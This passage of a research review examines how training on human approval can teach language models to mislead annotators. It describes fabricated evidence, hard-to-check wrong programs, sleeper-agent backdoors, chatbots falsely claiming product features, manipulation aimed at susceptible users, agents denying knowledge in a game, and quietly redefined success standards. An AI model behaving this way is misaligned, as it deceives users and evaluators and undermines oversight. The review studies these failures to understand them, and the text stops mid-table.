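Error rates rose for 71% of annotators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few gullible annotators are unlikely to explain the result. The average rise was statistically significant in each case, though only narrowly in programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten annotators.

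Annotators also don't appear to have become careless. Those judging answers used their full three minutes before and after the model was trained. Those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward, which depended only on correctness, and had people judge outputs for 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, and false acceptance rose much less than with the proxies, so reinforcement learning itself does not seem to be the cause of the larger increase. The question-answering model trained this way was not rewarded for explaining well, so its explanations were often unconvincing, and annotators tended to say they were unsure.

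### A wrong argument and a wrong program

The answer about open-access journals, which an annotator approved because of its statistics, shows how the arguments changed. The question was what redirecting funds to these journals would do. The correct answer was that it could improve publications overall, but the model chose "cause publishers to have an increase in funds" both before and after training.

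Before training, the model argued that publishers would no longer need to charge readers and could spend the money they would have made from subscriptions. The flaw is easy to see, since they would no longer have that money. After training, the model began with what looked like quotations from the passage. One cited a 2006 study by John Houghton and Peter Sheehan and put the gains at $1.7 billion a year for the British economy and $16 billion for the American one, and another gave an estimate for Australia. Wen and colleagues describe this evidence as fabricated. Even if it were genuine, it would not support the answer, because it concerns national economies, not publishers' income.

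Other arguments changed in a similar way. Before training, the model sometimes drifted from defending one answer to defending the other, and annotators noticed. After training, it argued consistently for its chosen answer and made subtler logical errors, so annotators had fewer contradictions to help them catch mistakes.

In one programming problem, each person in a cinema queue wants a 25-rouble ticket and holds a single note of 25, 50 or 100 roubles. The clerk starts with no change, and the program must work out whether everyone can be served in order. A simple solution keeps count of the 25- and 50-rouble notes in the till.

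The program written before training instead read the notes of the people just ahead in the queue. Annotators saw from one line that it could crash by looking for a person who did not exist. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it checked its position in the queue before looking back. The annotator found no similar error, wrote five tests, and accepted the program after it passed them all.

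In another case, a wrong program passed all four of the annotator's tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The annotator was 100% confident in it. The program the model wrote for the same problem before training had failed the annotator's first test.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more complicated branching and fewer helper functions (named sub-programs that divide code into parts). For one problem, annotators found the missing condition in the program from before training by reading it, though it passed 58.1% of the APPS tests. They could not follow the program from after training, so they wrote three tests and accepted it when it passed them, though it passed only 32.6% of the APPS tests.

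Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for handling easy cases, which were most of what annotators had time to try. In that case, the model could mislead annotators without having any representation of them.

### Why annotators agreed with each other more than with the tests

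Wen and colleagues found that one annotator's verdicts on programs had a correlation of 0.63 with another's, 0.59 with the proxy reward (whether the program passed two easy tests) and 0.49 with correctness. Passing the easy tests therefore predicted annotators' approval better than correctness did.

The gap between 0.63 and 0.49 also suggests that annotators shared mistakes. Suppose that each verdict depended only on whether the program was correct, plus mistakes that different annotators made independently. The correlation between two annotators would then be the product of their correlations with correctness:

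0.49 × 0.49 ≈ 0.24

The observed 0.63 is far higher, so something besides correctness must have led the annotators to the same verdicts. Some of their agreement may be reasonable, since a program that passes 33 of 34 tests counts as wrong but two people might sensibly agree that it looks good. Annotators probably also agree because they try similar easy tests and miss the same bugs.

Adding annotators would help only up to a point. If these correlations held for everyone, the average verdict of a very large group would correlate with correctness at about 0.49 / √0.63 ≈ 0.62, compared with 0.49 for one person.

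### Unintended and deliberately induced misleading behaviour

Wen and colleagues use the term U-Sophistry for misleading behaviour that developers did not intend. They contrast it with I-Sophistry, which researchers induce on purpose to study it. Researchers have done this by telling a model to deceive people, training it on examples of bad behaviour, or giving it a reward designed to be exploitable. These experiments can show that a behaviour is possible, but not whether it would arise in ordinary training.

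The distinction matters because researchers often test detection methods on models they have deliberately made misleading. For example, Hubinger and others built a "sleeper agent" that writes flawed code when a trigger appears in its instructions. MacDiarmid and others used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect the sleeper agent's flawed code. The probe scored 99.3% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

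Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own model, and it did little better than guessing even after several modifications to improve it. They conclude that a probe that works on behaviour induced on purpose may not work on behaviour that arises unintentionally. There may also be less to detect in the unintended case. A sleeper agent is trained to behave differently when triggered, and that probably leaves a clear internal difference. A model that writes a bad program may have no internal sign that the program is bad. Its output would mislead the annotator, but would not be deceptive under definitions that require a systematic attempt to cause a false belief.

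### What a re-examination of the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that the experiment is closer to the induced kind. The models they trained with the experiment's code gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They found two likely causes in the question-answering set-up.

The code cut each passage to around 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o, a stronger language model, compared the full and shortened passages and classified 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to determine the correct answer. The reward model received only the question, the two choices and the model's argument, without any of the passage. Because the model being trained usually could not work out the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, training could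 improve little besides the persuasiveness of the argument.

Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward set-up. The first run largely followed the original code and reproduced its pattern: the proxy reward rose while accuracy slipped. In the second, they gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. The third run kept Llama 3.1 and the reasoning step but went back to missing and shortened passages.

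| Experiment | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | about 52% | about 50% |
| Corrected run with full passages | 49% | 72% |
| Corrected run with passages missing or cut again | not given | little better than chance |

With the full passages, the proxy and correctness rose together. The third run suggests that the gain in accuracy came more from the passages than from the new model or prompts. Training on approval may make a model more accurate if it can score well by answering correctly.

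Wen and colleagues reply to the critique in the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They say that cutting long inputs short is common in reinforcement-learning software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also call intentionality a spectrum and maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

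The point about hurried reviewers has some merit, because annotators do approve claims they have not checked, and a reward model then learns from those approvals. But the annotators in the study had the passage, so the reward model had much less information than the people it was supposed to stand in for. The defence of cutting inputs is weaker, because few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it mostly could not answer. Chandna and colleagues are slightly unfair to say that the paper never mentions these features, since an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs and the passage is not among them. Still, few readers would notice this, and the paper presents its training as standard practice.

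The critique reran only one of the three set-ups and did not use human annotators, so it does not show whether people would accept more of the corrected model's mistakes. If false acceptance also rose from 46.7% to 70.2% for that model, wrong answers that annotators accepted would still fall from about 24% of all answers (0.51 × 0.467) to about 20% (0.28 × 0.702), because the model would be wrong less often. Users would be slightly better off overall, although each remaining mistake would be harder to catch.

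Chandna and colleagues report no reward hacking in the third run, but this is also limited reassurance because they define reward hacking as the proxy rising while accuracy falls. A rising proxy with accuracy stuck near chance would not meet that definition, yet it would still fit the original finding that approval rose with little gain in correctness.

The programming result has held up better. The training code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. However, the reward was a hand-written rule that favoured programs passing two easy tests. The result therefore shows that optimising for a weak check can fool people who use similar checks, but not that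 a reward model trained on human labels would have the same effect.

Before training, people checked outputs with the passage or the code in front of them, so faults in the later training do not affect the false acceptance rates from those checks.

### An assistant that knew the answer

Two later studies avoid one of these problems, because the assistant had the facts it needed. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised a shopper who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the shopper had to ask about them. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper and supplied the training feedback, so the training used no human preferences.

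The researchers trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation. Simulated satisfaction rose during training, while the usefulness of the purchases fell below zero. They trained another version on what they call hindsight feedback, which is ratings given after the simulated shopper had learned how the purchase turned out.

They then had 200 people use one of the two versions of the chatbot, both based on Llama-3-8B, in ten shopping scenarios. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked the required feature and otherwise up to 1 depending on price, while buying nothing scored 0. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

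| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer might miss the problem because people liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought (first row). The human study did not include the chatbot as it was before either kind of training, so it cannot show how much harm training on immediate ratings did. It does show that the timing of feedback matters, at least in these ten scenarios.

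*Machine Bullshit*, by Liang and colleagues, examines what the same kind of trained model claimed about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. A language model classified the claims, but this is a simpler task than labeling paltering or vague wording, on which people in the same study hardly agreed.

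The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs by asking it multiple-choice questions about the product. After training, its beliefs still seemed to follow the facts, but its claims followed the facts much less closely. In the question-answering experiment, the model often lacked the information to answer correctly, whereas the marketplace model had been told that the feature was missing and claimed that the product had it.

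Training also changed which kind of misleading statement did the most damage. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse people's purchases were when the chatbot used each kind. The loss linked to paltering, which misleads with literally true statements, grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 after it on the usefulness scale, while the loss linked to unverified claims stayed about the same, at 0.58 before and 0.53 after. Annotators who check only whether each sentence is true would miss paltering.

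In the marketplace task, the simulated shopper supplied the reward without access to the product's features, and in the reading task, the reward model did so without access to the passage. Whether the evaluator has the relevant facts may predict misleading output better than whether developers intended it. Real annotators are in a similar position when they judge a claim they have no time or means to check.

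The marketplace was also designed so that an honest answer could disappoint the shopper. All four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked rose by 27–58% in the marketplace, but by only 8–10% on a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 different assistant roles.

### What is known about models in use

Companies also train models on user reactions, such as a thumbs-up, and these may not reward the same behaviour as paid annotators' labels do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned manipulative tactics. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behave normally with everyone else. An annotator who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

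Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has encouraged misleading behaviour in real products. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it had become excessively flattering. The same paper summarises work by Sharma and others on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Sharma and others found, in preference data from the AI company Anthropic, that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which preference data can make the reward favour such agreement and change a model's behaviour. Sycophancy is a narrower fault than defending wrong answers in general, but it shows that a preference in the labels can affect a product used by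 the public.

Preference training does not always make models more dishonest. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found no significant difference in how often model versions with and without preference training faked answers, but six versions are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

The before-and-after experiments by Wen and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues all used models with seven or eight billion parameters. Liang and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, but did not compare them before and after RLHF, so the effect of that training cannot be isolated from their results. The size of the effect in the leading models of 2026 is therefore unknown, and could plausibly be larger or smaller. A more capable model can earn approval by being right more often, as in the corrected reading experiment, but it may also be better at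 defending a wrong answer.

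## Labeling deception itself: the annotated datasets of 2026

In the marketplace experiment, Liang and colleagues could tell a lie from a mistake because they had chosen what the chatbot knew about each product. Annotators who see the same claim in an ordinary conversation can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but the text alone may not show what the chatbot knew or was trying to achieve.

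Several research groups published human labels for deception in 2026. They mostly worked with invented situations in which the relevant facts are on record, and they defined deception in different ways.

### Who labeled what

In *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) collected human labels to test a deception detector. They had the language model DeepSeek-R1 answer 600 prompts from DeceptionBench, an existing test, with 120 prompts each on the economy, healthcare, education, entertainment and social interaction. Each output contained a response and a "thought", in which the model described its view of the situation, as instructed in the prompt. Two experts on deception by language models independently labeled every thought and every response as deceptive or not. They looked for falsification (inventing facts), concealment (leaving out material risks) and equivocation (vague wording that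 hides a problem). They disagreed on 86 of the 1,200 labels and settled those by discussion.

In one example, the model plays the publicist of a celebrity whose popularity is falling and is asked to write a tweet with a made-up health excuse. DeepSeek-R1 blamed exhaustion and dehydration and added that a doctor had ordered rest. The experts labeled both the thought and the tweet as deceptive. They could do this without investigating anyone's health because the prompt asked for an invented excuse. But since the user requested the deception, the label shows only that the model helped to deceive the public, not that it had a deceptive aim of its own.

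*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test built on software-engineering tasks, distinguishes active from passive deception. In active deception, the user asks for something impossible without asking for deception, and the model notices the problem but presents the goal as achievable. If the model does not notice, the response counts as a hallucination or a failure of ability. In passive deception, the user openly asks for help misleading other people, for example with a report that a failed software release succeeded. Any substantive help counts as deceptive, even if the model adds a warning.

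Two of the researchers independently labeled 50 responses of each kind, and a third settled their disagreements. For active deception, they relied mainly on the model's written "thought" for evidence that it had noticed the problem. For passive deception, they needed only the request and the final answer.

Asad and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5-Nano, as a judge to label text in place of a person. The judge saw the question, the responding model's reasoning and final answer, and a reference such as a true statement or a description of honest behaviour. The researchers instructed it to identify who would be misled, what false belief would result, and what evidence pointed to deliberate misleading. To check the judge, they recruited undergraduate and graduate volunteers, who labeled responses without knowing which model had written them or how the judge had labeled them. The researchers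 then compared the judge's labels with the volunteers' majority label, leaving out items labeled "unclear".

Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, had language models play a game in which four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that does not share it. The fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses a point. One agent, the informed agent, receives a message identifying the death room, and the others do not know that anyone has this information. Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 games, for a total of 392.

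Three model judges labeled the messages in each game. Fixed rules then combined those labels with the game's events to sort the informed agent's behaviour into one of eight categories. For example, an agent "disclosed" if it named the death room, "lured" if it proposed that room to another agent, and "withheld" if it stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. Three people then classified 24 games as a check.

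| Study | Annotators | Items labeled by people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Two experts | 600 thoughts, 600 responses | 93.8% and 91.8% with each other |
| Liu and colleagues | Two researchers | 50 active cases, 50 passive cases | 92.0% and 90.0% with each other |
| Casey and colleagues | Three annotators | 24 games | 85% with the automatic category, 91% with its broader group |
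| Asad and colleagues | Student volunteers | Responses not labeled "unclear" | F1 of 0.916 between the majority label and the model judge |

The figures for the game and for the student volunteers compare people with an automatic label, so they do not measure how often people agreed with each other. The game's figures are also imprecise. With 24 games, one game shifts an annotator's agreement by about four percentage points, so 91% means roughly two disagreements per person.

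### How the definition changes the result

Casey and colleagues count the informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others, so silence can be enough. By that definition, the models were deceptive in 73% of games. Only one of the 392 games fell into the category for false statements about a room or about the agent's own knowledge, and three into the category for agents that offered to take the death room and then went elsewhere. Nearly all the rest were luring and withholding. Under a definition that requires an explicit falsehood, such as the one Ren and colleagues use for lying, the rate could be as low as about 1%. (Some luring messages may have contained false statements too, as may some games that mixed honest and deceptive behaviour.)

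How deceptive a model appears also depends on the definition, and a single "deception rate" would hide differences between types of deception. Grok 4.6 was deceptive in all its games as the informed agent, but in 69% of them it only withheld information. In the software tests by Liu and colleagues, when the prompts contained no added reward or pressure, GPT-5.5 actively deceived the user about an impossible request in 2.5% of cases, and showed passive deception, in which it helped a user mislead someone else, in 44.2%.

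### High agreement and how common deception is

Agreement percentages are hard to compare unless one knows what share of the items the annotators called deceptive. Suppose two annotators agree on 92% of items and each calls half of them deceptive. They would agree on half of the items by chance, so kappa is:

(0.92 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.84

If each calls 85% of the items deceptive, chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is:

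(0.92 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.69

The annotators disagree on 8 items in 100 in both cases, but kappa is lower in the second.

This helps to explain some of the uneven results that Cai and colleagues report:

| Items | Agreement | Kappa | Share labeled deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All thoughts | 93.8% | 0.870 | 39.5% |
| All responses | 91.8% | 0.836 | 47.3% |
| Education thoughts | 88.3% | 0.680 | 23.3% |
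| Education responses | 78.3% | 0.554 | 42.5% |

The experts called few education thoughts deceptive, which lowers kappa. With the same agreement and an even split between deceptive and non-deceptive labels, kappa would have been about 0.77. Kappa was lower still for education responses because the experts disagreed more, not because of the split, which was close to even. Based on the percentages, they differed on 26 of the 120 education responses, compared with 23 of the 480 responses in the other four subjects.

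Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling strategic vagueness from simplification for teaching. That may be right for some scenarios, but one they print in full doesn't involve teaching. In it, a conference speaker wants to claim a national award they never won. Promotional language may be as much of a problem. In a scenario about advertising a private college that has no elite partnerships, the model wrote that the college was "actively expanding" them. Two careful people could disagree about whether that is a lie, a hopeful phrase or ordinary advertising.

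The overall agreement is still much higher than in *Machine Bullshit*, where people who labeled paltering and vague qualifiers agreed little more than by chance. Expertise is one possible reason. Another is that many DeceptionBench prompts explicitly ask the model to deceive, so the experts often had to decide only whether it complied. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that anyone could label subtle deception as consistently in ordinary chatbot answers.

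Liu and colleagues report kappas only for agreement between the final human labels and a model judge (0.848 for active deception and 0.913 for passive), not between their two researchers. These figures allow a rough estimate of the researchers' kappas. The judge agreed with the human labels on 96% of passive cases, so a kappa of 0.913 implies chance agreement of about 0.54. If the researchers' labels had a similar split, their 90% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.78. For active deception, the researchers agreed with each other as often as the judge agreed with the final labels, so their kappa was probably near 0.85.

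The F1 score of 0.916 from Asad and colleagues needs similar care. It is less impressive than it seems, because a judge that flagged every response would score about 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged responses that the volunteers also called deceptive (0.944), and recall, the share of responses the volunteers called deceptive that the judge flagged (0.889). Together with the matching figures for non-deceptive responses, these imply that the volunteers called about 68% of the remaining items deceptive, which is why flagging everything would score so high. The same figures correspond to about 89% agreement between the judge and the volunteers and a kappa of about 0.75.

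Leaving out the "unclear" items probably raised the score as well, because a judge was likely to have trouble with cases that people could not settle. When the judge labels a whole dataset, it has to label such items too.

### Checking a model judge against people

Researchers use model judges because people cannot label every response. Liu and colleagues had 5,040 responses from seven models and human labels for 100 of them. They tried three models as judges and chose Kimi-K2.6, which matched the final human labels on 94 of the 100, compared with 89 for GLM-5.2 and 88 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi-K2.6's figure is probably slightly too high because they used the same responses to choose the judge and to measure its agreement. With only 100 responses, it is also uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

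All three candidate judges were also among the seven models under test, so a judge might have been lenient with its own answers. There is no obvious sign of this. Kimi-K2.6 gave itself the highest rate of passive deception of any model, 99.2% without added reward or pressure.

A harder problem is that nobody has checked the human labels. Researchers validate the judge by its agreement with people, then treat its labels as sound on that basis. If the people share a blind spot, a judge with the same blind spot will score better than one without it.

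Suppose that 60 of 100 responses are deceptive, and that the annotators miss the 12 most polished ones, labeling only 48 as deceptive. A judge that makes the same 12 mistakes agrees with the annotators on all 100 responses, while a perfect judge agrees on only 88. Researchers who choose the judge by agreement would pick the flawed one, report perfect validation, and estimate the rate of deception at 48% instead of 60%.

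A third researcher or a joint discussion does not remove this kind of error, because nobody looks again at an answer that both annotators accepted.

Shared mistakes of this kind are plausible because annotators are most likely to miss the most convincing deceptive answers. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive text. Asad and colleagues showed annotators pairs of deceptive responses to the same prompt and asked which they would be more likely to follow. In 78% of the pairs, they chose the response that the model had rated itself able to defend more firmly, although they could not see the rating. However, the annotators were choosing advice, not looking for deception, and the responses may have differed in other ways.

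Asad and colleagues also gave the same instructions and the same 600 responses to three other model judges. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39, for Gemini 3.8 Flash and the study's main judge, GPT-5-Nano, to 0.80, for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers describe their deception rates as upper bounds compared with those of stricter judges. They add that agreement between judges does not measure accuracy, because "no ground-truth deception label exists for these responses."

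Any mistakes in the judge's labels carry over into later results. Asad and colleagues tested whether a model's own rating of how likely its answer is to be true can reveal deception. When nobody had asked for a false answer, this rating separated the responses that the judge, GPT-5-Nano, had flagged as deceptive from the rest with an AUROC of up to 0.89. (AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random deceptive item a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) This result measures how well the rating predicts the judge's labels, and the rating may predict actual deception better or worse.

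The detector that Cai and colleagues built had a better test, because two experts labeled all 600 responses. It breaks a prompt into single facts and checks whether the response omits, falsifies, avoids or obscures each one. These criteria are nearly the same as the experts', which were falsification, concealment and equivocation. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.899 for a model simply asked whether the response was deceptive. Some of that lead may come from the overlap between the detector's criteria and the experts'.

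Cai and colleagues also tried the detector on 47 longer dialogues with labels from another test, OpenDeception. They counted a dialogue as deceptive if OpenDeception recorded cheating by the model, successful or not. A model simply asked for a verdict scored 0.399, and a judge with instructions from DeceptionBench scored 0.304. Cai and colleagues attribute these low scores to the judges missing deception spread over several turns. But a judge that missed it entirely should score about 0.5. A score far below that means the judge tended to rank the dialogues in the opposite order to the labels. With so few dialogues, this could be chance, or the judges may have been assessing something different from what the labels recorded.

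### Can anyone label the intent?

Smith and colleagues make the more basic objection that evaluating a deception detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that such examples do not yet exist. Strategic deception depends on a system's beliefs and goals, and its behaviour usually has several possible explanations. If researchers give a model a deceptive role, it may only be following instructions. If they look for deceptive plans in its written reasoning, they miss any that it does not write down. Smith and colleagues think the proposed ways around these problems are valuable but not enough on their own.

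The objection applies to much of the data described above. The publicist's tweet was written on instruction, and so was every response in the passive software cases. The "thoughts" are also doubtful evidence, because the models wrote them on request. Casey and colleagues also asked the agents in their game for private thoughts, but kept these out of the classification, partly because a model may know that its thoughts are being recorded.

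Liu and colleagues deliberately define deception narrowly enough that annotators do not have to judge intent. If a model reports a successful release when the request describes a failed one, two people can compare the texts, and anyone who relies on the report is misled regardless of what went on inside the model. This label is enough for a company that wants to stop its coding assistant from writing false reports, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a system would deceive its developers in pursuit of a goal.

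A stronger reply is to establish what the system knows without relying on the text that annotators judge. Ren and colleagues do so by asking a model about the same fact in neutral wording. In the room game, the informed agent receives the name of the death room in a message, so its knowledge is part of the design.

In a variation of the game, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, but not which one. Deceptive behaviour fell sharply in six of the eight models, but the number of games in the category for false statements rose from 1 to 42, with Grok 4.6 accounting for 28 of them. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. These cases are especially clear because the record contains both the message the agent received and its denial, so an annotator can label the denial as a lie without guessing what the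 agent believed.

The agent's purpose is still uncertain. All the agents are told to maximise their score, and the informed agent is told that its knowledge is secret, so a denial may simply follow the rules. Casey and colleagues answer that a deceptive move is still deceptive when it is rational, though they accept that a model may be less inclined to avoid deception in a game than in real use. Their answer works for lying but is less convincing for strategic deception in Smith and colleagues' sense, which also depends on the agent's aim.

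Researchers can also compare a model's answers to the same request under different conditions. In one case that Liu and colleagues describe, a user asks for a test plan that proves an approval system has no defects and guarantees no new faults for 12 months. The team has three days and 50 test records. Without added pressure, GPT-5.5 said the tests could not prove this. When the prompt included pressure to deliver, the model redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the current tests, and concluded that the system met that standard. It did not clearly say it had changed the standard.

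The first answer is good evidence that the model could recognise the problem, which helps rule out ignorance as an explanation for the second. An annotator who saw only the second plan would find it detailed and consistent, and could easily approve it. Across the active cases, pressure raised GPT-5.5's rate of deception from 2.5% to 55.0%.

A study can record the aim of a conversation without recording whether the chatbot knew the right answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026), a study of trust in advice, assigned a chatbot an answer to argue for on questions with known solutions. When the assigned answer was wrong, the conversation was an attempt to cause a false belief, whether or not the chatbot could have solved the question itself. Single statements would be harder to label. In one conversation, for example, a human adviser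 used mistaken reasoning to argue for the correct answer.

Asking the model afterwards is a less dependable way to establish what it knew. Asad and colleagues showed two models their own earlier answers in a fresh conversation and asked how likely each was to be true. When nobody had requested a false answer, average ratings ranged from 0.16 to 0.56 for responses flagged as deceptive, depending on the model and dataset, and from 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. The team then tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a female name. Two of these models, asked in the original conversation, rated their false answers 0.84 and 0.87 on average. Asad and colleagues say that these models behave as though they believe the false answers. If they do believe them, the answers are errors rather than lies,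 but if the training changed only what the models report, the answers are lies that this method cannot detect.

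## What random and systematic label errors do to a trained model

Random mistakes in human labels mostly make a model trained on them less confident. Systematic mistakes can train it to give the wrong answer, and more labels with the same mistakes then make it more confident in that answer. Both results follow from short calculations that assume the model fits its labels well.

### Labels that accept or reject a text

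Suppose annotators label texts as sound or misleading, and a developer trains a classifier on the labels. Let p be the true probability that a text with certain features is sound. If annotators give the wrong label at a fixed rate e, whatever the text, they will call it sound with probability:

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

When e is below one half, this probability is above 50% exactly when p is. With an error rate of 20%, for example, a true probability of 90% appears as 74%, and one of 10% appears as 26%. A classifier that chooses the more likely label therefore makes the same choices as one trained on perfect labels. It needs more examples to do so (roughly 1 / 0.6², or 2.8 times as many) because the difference between 74% and 26% is harder to detect than the difference between 90% and 10%.

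Now suppose that the error rate depends on the text, and that annotators accept 65% of fluent misleading texts. None of these texts is sound, but 65% of them are labeled sound. A classifier that fits these labels will call such texts sound and be wrong every time. More data doesn't correct this, because it only gives the developer a more precise estimate of how often annotators are fooled. The observed share would typically fall within about five percentage points of 65% with 100 labels, and within half a point with 10,000.

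Error rates below one half can also do harm if they differ between sound and misleading texts. The annotator in the earlier example accepted 90% of sound texts and 40% of misleading ones. If a text has probability p of being sound, the probability that this annotator accepts it is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.5p, which reaches 50% when p is 20%. A classifier trained on these labels would therefore accept any text with more than a 20% chance of being sound. It would still rank the texts correctly, so a developer who knew both error rates could correct this by accepting only texts that score above 65%. But measuring those rates requires gold labels, and a single cut-off won't work if fluent and clumsy texts have different error rates.

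### Labels that compare two answers

Reward models usually learn from comparisons. In the standard approach, which Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, set out, the difference between two answers' rewards is the log-odds that annotators prefer the first:

reward(A) − reward(B) = ln [P(A preferred) / P(B preferred)]

This is the same Bradley–Terry model that researchers used to analyse the French arena votes. Suppose careful annotators would prefer an accurate answer to a fluent wrong one 80% of the time. The reward model would then score the accurate answer higher by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. If a quarter of the labels flip at random, the accurate answer is preferred in 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 65% of labels, and its lead shrinks to 0.62. If fluency instead sways annotators to prefer the wrong answer 60% of the time, the lead becomes −0.41 and the reward model favours the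 wrong answer.

Training the language model on these rewards then magnifies the differences, although developers add a penalty for moving far from the model's starting point. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the standard result that this training, if carried out perfectly, multiplies the odds of A relative to B by exp(reward gap / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The table applies this result to the three cases.

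| Labels | Reward gap | Change in odds of the accurate answer, λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators | 1.39 | × 16 | × 256 |
| 25% random flips | 0.62 | × 3.4 | × 12 |
| Annotators swayed by fluency | −0.41 | × 0.44 | × 0.20 |

A developer can make up for random label flips by weakening the penalty, but doing so when the errors are systematic makes the wrong answer even more likely. Real training never reaches this ideal outcome, and a reward model has to fit many pairs at once, so the direction of these effects matters more than the exact figures.

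### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Shen and colleagues randomly swapped the preferred and rejected labels in a growing share of answer pairs from four public preference datasets, then trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on the altered data. They conclude that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were swapped.

Their figures for 30% are less reassuring. The reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and the data. The worst case was a Llama-2 model trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. Its loss of a fifth is large because guessing already gets half of the pairs right. If its best accuracy was 70%, for example, 79% of that would be about 55%. On two of the datasets, UltraFeedback and the LMSYS arena votes, every model kept at least 92%.

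The reward models also became less confident, as the calculation predicts. With more flips, the probability they gave to the preferred answer moved towards 50% but did not reverse. The shift was fastest with HH-RLHF and the LMSYS votes, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF was noisier to begin with.

Part of the test used held-out labels from the same datasets, so if annotators regularly preferred fluent wrong answers, a reward model that did the same would count as accurate. The experiment provides good evidence about the effects of random label flips but little evidence about the effects of mistakes already in the data.

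In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on preferences graded from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). They corrupted the grades in two ways. What they call "systematic shift noise" moves a grade by one step, while random noise replaces it with any of the seven grades. The table shows average scores on RewardBench, a test of reward models on which guessing would score about 0.5.

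| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one step | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to systematic errors. They say the one-step noise represents annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate how strong a preference is. But in their definition each grade moves up or down with equal probability, so the errors largely cancel out. A single step can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it can't reverse the preference. The noise also doesn't depend on the text. Testing the kind of error that Hosking and colleagues found would require always moving grades towards the more assertive answer.

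Randomly corrupting half of the labels also reverses only about 21% of clear preferences, less than the 30% that Shen and colleagues flipped, because a randomly chosen grade contradicts a clear preference three times in seven.

### How noisy public preference data might be

These experiments start from real labels and treat them as correct. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated how many of the original labels in five public datasets were already wrong:

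| Dataset | Who labeled it | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
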